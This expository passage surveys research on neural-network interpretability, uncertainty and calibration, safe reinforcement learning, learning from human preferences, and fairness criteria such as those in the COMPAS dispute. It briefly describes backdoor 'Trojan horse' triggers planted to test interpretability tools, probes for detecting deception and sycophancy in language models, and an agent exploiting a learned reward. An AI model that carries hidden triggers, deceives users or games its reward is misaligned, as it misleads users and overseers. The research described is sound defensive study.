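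In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

Simonyan and colleagues' plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. This is because the formula multiplies the gradient by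 the input, so the object's shape stays visible whatever the gradient is.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test results may have depended on the images as much as on the methods. When an image contains only a digit on a black background, even a map from a random network may highlight the digit, just as a correct map would. ImageNet photographs often have a single centered object too. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should focus on different things. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those for untrained networks highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

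Yona and Greenfeld showed that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They did not show that its maps can be trusted on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, and they tested only random weights, not shuffled labels. They agreed that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too easy to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

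### What a layer keeps

Another group of methods examines whole layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover a photograph from the activations it had produced. If Φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer and Φ₀ is the list for the original photograph, they looked for the image that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where R penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbors. They started from random noise and followed the gradient. Several runs gave several images, and the differences between them showed what the layer had discarded.

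Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a network like AlexNet kept almost photographic detail of an image, while deeper layers allowed more and more variation. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's representations, and recovered colors and rough outlines even from the final class probabilities. Both pairs wanted to understand what these networks represent. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledged that similar inversion algorithms already existed, but those algorithms were for older kinds of network and didn't use penalties based on natural images.

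Keeping information is different from keeping it in a usable form. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a lion in the savannah. The raw computer file of a photograph contains everything a person needs to know about the lion, but only someone looking at the picture will escape in time. To measure usable information, they trained a simple classifier on the activations hₖ of each layer k,

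probabilities = softmax(Whₖ + b),

and kept the network itself unchanged. They compared these *linear probes* to thermometers placed throughout the network, and intended them for understanding and for diagnosing faulty designs.

On a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because nothing in the training had required the middle layers to make the labels easier to predict.

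However, a successful probe doesn't prove that a network has learned something, because even random layers can make information easier to extract. On handwritten digits, a probe on the pixels had an error of 8%, while one on the layers of an *untrained* network had an error of only 2%. A network may also never use the information that a probe finds. Probes are still among the most widely used of the early tools. *LPASS* (2025) lists studies that apply them to false statements by language models, and one that uses them to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

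### Single units or directions

Activation maximization assumes that single units are the right things to look at. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this in the same 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. Let φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer. A unit corresponds to one entry in the list, but one can also choose a random list of weights v and compute the weighted sum

v · φ(x) = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …

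Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that gave the highest values for single units and for random directions in the space of activations, using a handwritten digit dataset and AlexNet. Both sets of images seemed equally meaningful. For example, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole instead of in individual units. But they judged the images by eye, and people readily find a common theme in any small set of pictures.

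Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a count. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wood and the color red. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with the places marked for each concept:

score = area in both ÷ area in either.

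A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it did not affect how the networks ranked. In a network trained on scenes, people found the automatic label accurate for 71% of the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, but for only 37% in the first.

To test the claim about directions, Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations of that last convolutional layer by a random rotation Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers as before, so any change in the number of detectors must come from the choice of directions. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match concepts on the list better than random mixtures of units do. The group wanted to understand how networks work, and it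 had the usual funders. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the paper, acknowledges US government agencies, Google and Amazon among others.

Olah and colleagues found both results broadly consistent with their experience. Random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than individual neurons did. They also showed a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars, and concluded that neurons may not be the right pieces for understanding a network.

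In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed an explanation they called *superposition*. On this view, a network stores features as directions, and it can store more features than it has units if the directions overlap. For example, two units can hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and max(0, z) sets the negative values to 0, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are present together, each comes out at only half strength. Overlap therefore causes little error when features rarely occur together, as with cat faces and car bodies.

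Superposition would explain why one unit can respond to unrelated things and why directions that don't match any unit can still be meaningful. It doesn't by itself explain the 80% drop that Bau and colleagues found, which suggests that training also favors single units to some extent.

### From pictures to mechanisms

This work led unusually directly to mechanistic interpretability. In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free software library that grew out of DeepDream. In 2020, Olah and a team at OpenAI used pictures like DeepDream's to study *circuits*, small groups of connected units that carry out a recognizable step. For example, they found a car detector whose weights combined window detectors at the top with wheel detectors at the bottom. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where his team began studying language models.

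The team's tool for separating overlapping features was the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations h, computes a longer list of features f = max(0, Wh + b), and tries to rebuild the activations from them as ĥ = Df. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ.

The second term keeps most features at zero for any given input, so each one has to represent something fairly specific. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most, much as Szegedy and colleagues did for units and random directions. Erhan and colleagues' 2009 report cites work from 2007 that had already imposed sparsity on autoencoders with more features than inputs, though its purpose was to train better networks rather than to explain trained ones.

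*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a shift from methods that relate inputs to outputs, such as saliency maps, toward a complete account of a network's internal computation. It compares this shift to psychology's move from observing behavior to studying the brain. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, argues that looking inside models might let developers block every trick for getting around the models' safeguards. He adds that opaque models can't make some decisions, such as those on mortgages, because the law requires lenders to explain them.

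By 2025, some leading researchers had lowered their expectations for interpretability. That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave the autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told Rob Wiblin in July that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw the field as one useful tool among many. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, treating the whole project as a mistake after more than a decade of work.

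### Did safety researchers reinvent earlier work?

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a different criticism in 2023. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts, he argued that interpretability research had produced few tools that help with real problems. He also argued that safety researchers had reinvented or renamed earlier ideas. When another writer defended such reframing as productive, Casper replied in a comment that the safety community's work on superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He added that safety researchers had wasted effort on toy problems because they had failed to see that reverse-engineering a network is a form of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs.

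The charge is fair about the problem and its vocabulary. Mainstream researchers already used "disentangled" to describe the opposite of superposition, a representation in which each unit stands for one meaningful factor. Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues both framed their experiments in those terms. A student who learned the subject from posts about superposition could easily miss the large literature on disentanglement.

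The claim is less fair to the people who started the work. *Feature Visualization* cites Erhan, Simonyan, Szegedy, Mahendran and Bau, and discusses the disagreement about random directions. Olah had been part of that literature since 2015 and didn't need to reinvent it. Later researchers also kept the names "linear probe" and "sparse autoencoder", which makes the older work easy to find. The account of when the benefits of overlapping features outweigh their drawbacks went beyond the 2013 paper, which reported that directions could be meaningful but did not explain why.

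Reusing old ideas is also normal in mainstream research. Others had inverted networks before Mahendran and Vedaldi, and integrated gradients came from economics. But those papers cited their predecessors, and Casper's objection is strongest where safety researchers did not.

The separation has since narrowed. David Bau, who led *Network Dissection*, and Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research.

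Casper's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. Zeiler and Fergus had used their pictures to build a more accurate network, and Ribeiro and colleagues had used the snow in the wolf photographs to plant a flaw and check whether people could find it. Seven years later, Casper discussed a similar test, which he had helped to develop, with Filan (2023) on a podcast about AI risk. The test hides "Trojan horses" in a network, so that certain triggers produce wrong answers, and measures whether interpretability tools help to find them.

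## Unfamiliar inputs, confidence and safe learning

Networks can fail on inputs unlike their training data, even when nobody has planted a Trojan horse to make them fail on particular inputs. Between 2014 and 2017, mainstream researchers studied whether a network's stated confidence could help predict these failures. Others looked for ways to prevent damage during reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

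### Why a classifier always has an answer

A classifier for cats, dogs and foxes divides 100% of its confidence among those three labels, whatever the picture shows. No label means "none of these". The softmax function does the dividing, by turning the scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ into

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Suppose a photograph gets scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the confidences are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Suppose a picture of television static then gets −8, −9 and −10. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the answer is again "cat" with 66.5% confidence, even though such low scores could be a sign that the picture matches nothing. Wider differences raise the confidence quickly. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 86.7% for cat, and 6, 3 and 0 give 95.0%.

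The differences between a network's scores tend to widen far from the training data. A network of max(0, z) units computes a function made of straight pieces, so as an input moves farther away, the scores eventually rise or fall along straight lines, usually at different rates. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a case where a point well outside the training data gets a probability of 1. They warn that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence.

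### Confident answers to meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to see how high a classifier's confidence could go. They used a copy of AlexNet and a small digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. Their algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each label. At each step it randomly altered one of these images, and the new image replaced the current best for any label on which it scored higher. One version altered pixels independently and produced images resembling static. The other evolved a formula that computes each pixel's color from its position, which produced regular patterns.

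Both versions reached 99.99% confidence on digits within 50 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the static images reached a median confidence of only 21.6% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 labels reached 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. The algorithm found fragments that set a label apart from the others, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, rather than the recognizable pictures Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for.

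Their main explanation is that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its labels. The region for "lion" may be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, and the classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside the region even if it is far from any of those photographs. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could lower its confidence on static, but in 2014 such models did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

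Nguyen and colleagues also added a label for "fooling images" and retrained the networks. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, partly because the new network had learned to recognize the style of the evolved patterns. That network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 *recognizable* pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula.

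The 2014 paper names driverless cars and security cameras as systems someone might exploit this way. But it is mainly about how computer vision differs from human vision, so it is a borderline case under a rule that counts papers by their aims.

### Using low confidence as a warning

Fooling images and adversarial examples come from a deliberate search, so studying them reveals little about inputs that are unfamiliar by accident. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested such accidental cases in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their method treats an input as suspect if the network's highest softmax probability is low. To measure how well this works without choosing a cutoff, they used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one (50% for guessing).

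| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier was on average 91% confident about pure noise, so its confidence can't be read as a probability. Lower confidence can still signal an unfamiliar input, because the classifier is even more confident about most real digits. The method works worst when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data, as weblogs resemble newspapers. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained an extra component to tell clean inputs from noisy ones. In a speech recognition task, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%,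 even though the test noises differed from those in training.

The paper appeared in October 2016 and cites *Concrete Problems*, then four months old, for the point that estimating when a model is wrong matters greatly to AI safety. In this case, the AI risk community's agenda seems to have given mainstream researchers a reason for their work. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also overlaps with what MIRI called "inductive ambiguity" in its 2016 agenda.

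*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) soon reported a method that accepted 95% of familiar images while letting through only 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. Yet the 2021 survey still described the baseline as hard to beat as a general-purpose method, so large gains on particular pairs of datasets probably did not carry over to every task.

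### Asking several networks

Another way to detect an unfamiliar input is to get several answers and see whether they agree. Gal and Ghahramani found a cheap way to do this with dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network T times. The prediction is the average,

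(1/T) · (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_T),

and the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. If four runs give the label "5" probabilities of 0.99, 0.02, 0.97 and 0.10, the average is 0.52, while a single run could have suggested near certainty either way.

The theory behind this is Bayesian. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and an ideal reasoner would average the predictions of all of them, weighted by how probable each setting is. That calculation is far too large for a deep network, but Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates it for a particular kind of statistical model. In one test, they rotated a handwritten 1 through 12 positions and ran each image through the network 100 times. As the digit turned, the network's answer changed from 1 to 5 to 7. In the middle positions, the softmax output for a label varied across almost the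 whole range from 0 to 1, a sign that a person should look at the image.

On ordinary test data, averaging the runs gave more accurate predictions than turning dropout off. But when Gal and Ghahramani extended a record of carbon dioxide levels far beyond the training data, the networks gave senseless values with or without the new method, which only indicated that the predictions were highly uncertain. The amount of uncertainty depended on the design of the network. It kept growing with distance from the data in networks with max(0, z) units, but leveled off with another common type of unit.

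Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) of DeepMind proposed a simpler method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks, usually five, on the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then averaged the networks' probabilities. Training pushes the networks toward the same answers on familiar inputs, but their answers can differ on unfamiliar ones. For example, if three networks each assign 98% probability to a different one of three labels, the average is about 33% for each label, which is the maximum uncertainty possible with three labels.

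On ImageNet, a single network mislabeled 22.2% of images, while averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the error to 19.1%. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, also improved. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested digit classifiers on letters. The dropout method remained highly confident about some letters, while the ensemble became less certain as networks were added. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The researchers recommended adversarial training as an optional extra, but it helped less as the ensemble grew.

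An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run, and it gives limited protection against someone trying to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues had already evolved images to fool the averaged output of three networks with different designs, and images for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels received at least 90% confidence.

### Calibration

A model can handle familiar inputs well and still misstate its confidence in them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

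P(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

for every p. To measure how far a model falls short, they sorted its n answers into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (number of answers in bin ÷ n) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

A made-up set of 100 answers shows the calculation.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
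|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 | 84% | 11 points | 5.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 20 | 55% | 11 | 55% | 0 points | 0 |

The calibration error is 5.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 7 percentage points. A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model useful. For example, with ten equally common labels, a model that always guesses the same label with 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

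A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two labels. Guo and colleagues discovered "with great surprise" that this was no longer true of modern networks. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of an older design had a calibration error of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a more accurate network with 110 layers. The likely reason is the training objective, which imposes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right label. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

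Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 86.7% to 66.5%. Engineers choose T after training, using held-back labeled images. The scores stay in the same order, so the model's answers don't change. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method that fitted thousands of numbers instead raised it to 25.5%, because it overfitted the small set of held-back images.

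Temperature scaling assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it does not solve the problem Nguyen and colleagues raised, which was high confidence on unrecognizable images. If an image of static produces scores of 40, 20 and 0, dividing them by a temperature of 2 still gives the first label a probability above 99.99%.

The miscalibration appeared as networks became more accurate, which is also evidence that progress in deep learning would not fix such weaknesses by itself. In a later comparison, Ren and colleagues found little connection between calibration error and capability. Guo and colleagues gave practical safety reasons for their work. A car that cannot determine whether the road is clear should rely on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system with low confidence should hand over to a doctor. Judged by its stated aim, their paper has a better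 claim to be safety research than the first papers on adversarial examples.

Language models also end in a softmax, which spreads probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). But a user wants to know whether an *answer* is right, and one answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "Paris" 50%, "It is Paris" 40% and "Lyon" 10%, its confidence in Paris is 90%, although no single wording has more than half. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines basic properties of temperature scaling and cites recent work on how calibration about concepts emerges in models trained only on tokens. Good calibration on ordinary questions would not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones, because the same assumption about the source of the inputs applies. Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for a model that has read text on almost every subject.

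### Learning without doing damage

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things while it learns, whereas a classifier's mistakes do harm only when someone acts on them. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and adjusts it to increase J(π), its expected total reward. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning a policy that increases J(π) in problems where it also matters that the agent performs reasonably well or respects safety constraints, during or after training.

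Javier García and Fernando Fernández describe two families of safe reinforcement learning methods. One changes what the agent maximizes, for instance by adding a safety factor to the expected reward, and the other changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk to steer it away from danger. Their paper *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that starts from a safe but mediocre behavior and improves it cautiously. They tested it on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

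García and Fernández submitted the survey in December 2013, the same month that a well-known paper described a deep network that learned to play Atari games. A literature on "safe" learning agents therefore existed before deep learning had reached most of the field. This supports the argument that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition, but it doesn't shorten the lag, which concerns only deep learning.

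*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam and colleagues, brought constraints to neural networks. The designer specifies a cost, such as time spent in a forbidden area, and a limit d on its expected total J_C. Each update then solves

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ,

where D measures how differently the new policy behaves from the current one, πₖ. Keeping the steps small matters because the algorithm estimates reward and cost from the current policy's experience, and those estimates soon become unreliable for a policy that acts differently. The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but if the penalty is too small, the agent may find it worthwhile to break the rule and pay.

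Achiam and colleagues presented their method as the first of its kind to guarantee that a neural network policy keeps to its constraints throughout training. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the algorithm replaces the true reward and cost with linear estimates. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) criticized the method's heavy computation and reported better results with a simpler update. *CSPO* (2026), a later method in the same line, pushes harder toward safe behavior when a violation is large. All of these methods require someone to specify the cost, so they can't prevent kinds of damage the designer didn't foresee.

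### Learning from human approval

When nobody can write down the goal, an agent can learn it from people's reactions. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas first presented such a system, TAMER, in 2008. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. As Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's reaction to action a in situation s, and then chooses

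a = arg max Ĥ(s, a).

The agent receives no other reward and doesn't plan ahead, because an attentive trainer's feedback already takes the consequences into account. People take a moment to react, so in fast tasks the system spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.

In Knox and Stone's experiment, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred. Knox and Stone wanted to reduce trial and error, and remarked that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. Their model of the trainers' feedback, Ĥ, was a weighted sum of features rather than a deep network.

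Eight years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network r̂ learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model assumes that

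P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

which is softmax again. A second network meanwhile learns to act so as to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which includes planning ahead, unlike in TAMER.

With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks without ever receiving the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had a formula for a good one. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

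The 2017 paper acknowledges TAMER and a long line of similar work, and describes its main contribution as one of scale. Its stated motive is different, however. The introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems* for the concern that a system's objectives may not match human values. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped to write both the 2017 paper and *Concrete Problems*. TAMER and the 2017 paper each teach an agent by modeling human judgments, but a rule based on aims would clearly include the 2017 paper and would include TAMER only if avoiding car crashes is a sufficient safety aim.

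The experiments also showed that unfamiliar inputs are a problem when a system learns goals. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, much as an ensemble flags an unfamiliar image. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. In another test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so as the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward network had not been trained on. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

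## Fairness

From 2011 onward, fairness researchers proposed mathematical definitions of fair treatment, because software was already helping to decide who got a loan, which advertisements people saw and whether defendants went free before trial. They were trying to write down what they wanted, which designers don't have to do if they learn a reward model from human feedback.

Much of this work concerned simple statistical models, not deep networks. The best-known dispute was about a risk score for criminal defendants, and the main theorems apply to any method of prediction, including human judgment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions an early exception, a 2015 method that used a deep network to produce descriptions of people that left out a protected attribute such as race. Other researchers studied bias in word vectors, which many language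 systems used as inputs. Only these two parts of the field come close to safety research on deep learning, and both appeared after the first papers on adversarial examples, so including fairness research does little to shorten the lag.

### Definitions of fairness

The simplest proposal is to hide race, sex and similar attributes from the model. This rarely works, because other features often reveal them, as an address can reveal race. Another simple proposal, statistical parity, would require a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to it. A lender could comply by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. The rule would also exclude a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates.

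Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from individuals instead. Their principle is that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are, from 0 to 1, and let M(x) be the probabilities that the classifier gives to each outcome for person x. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

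D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

The element of chance is necessary because if every decision were a fixed yes or no, D could only be 0 or 1, and any two applicants less than 1 apart would have to get the same answer. The company can pursue its own interests within the limits that d sets, and it can use a standard method called linear programming to find the classifier that serves them best. Dwork and colleagues had in mind an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a bank used to decide which credit cards to show them.

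The hard part is choosing d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues wrote that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging aspects of their approach. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision.

Most later criteria compare groups and can be checked using only a record of predictions and outcomes. In the table, Y = 1 means the outcome happens, and Ŷ = 1 means the model predicts that it will. Each criterion requires the quantity in the middle column to be the same for every group.

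| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal | Meaning for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ = 1) | Share of applicants approved |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | Share approved among those who would repay |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) and P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | Share approved among those who would repay, and among those who would not |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) | Share of approved applicants who repay |
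| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given score s), for every s | Share who repay at each credit score |

Hardt and colleagues introduced two fairness criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity. A perfect predictor satisfies both, and they become easier to satisfy as a model gets more accurate. An engineer can also impose them after training, without changing the model. Suppose 80% of reliable borrowers in one group score above the cutoff for a loan, but only 60% in another. Lowering the second group's cutoff until 80% of its reliable borrowers pass achieves equal opportunity. Achieving equalized odds sometimes also requires making random decisions for some applicants. Hardt and colleagues argued that their approach moves the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data.

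They also proved that no criterion based only on groups, predictions and outcomes can distinguish between certain pairs of situations, even though people would judge one fair and the other unfair. The two situations produce exactly the same statistics, but their features are related to the outcome in different ways.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial program developed by Northpointe (now equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, examined the scores in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It contrasted a Black defendant who had a high score but faced no new charges with a white defendant who had a low score but later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

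ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the statistical case. Reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk and looked for new arrests within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
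| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had been given a higher-risk score. For Black defendants it was 805 ÷ (990 + 805), or about 45%, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had been given a lower-risk score, and it was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

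The company equivant objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. It argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either group. ProPublica agreed that such a score was right about 60% of the time for both groups, but answered that the remaining mistakes fell in opposite directions. The two sides were largely describing the same table, with ProPublica comparing error rates and equivant comparing the positive predictive values at the bottom.

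*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both descriptions. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and above, but the error rates differed at every cutoff. Some critics had called ProPublica's cutoff too low, but raising it did not remove the imbalance.

The data had two weaknesses that neither criterion can correct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reported that a mistake in building the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the predictive values of 63% and 59% are probably too high. The dataset also measured reoffending by new arrests, which are an imperfect sign of new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behavior, the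 records exaggerate that group's base rate, and even a score that predicts arrests perfectly will repeat the exaggeration.

COMPAS was also much simpler than the image classifiers of the time. Critics described it as a model with 137 inputs, the number of items on its questionnaire. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company equivant said that most of those items were not predictors of risk.

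### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The number correctly given a higher-risk score is

TP = pN · (1 − FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate. If the positive predictive value is PPV, then for every PPV correct higher-risk scores there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, which makes the number of false positives

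FP = TP · (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
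| Of these, higher-risk score | 300 | 180 |
| All higher-risk scores | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
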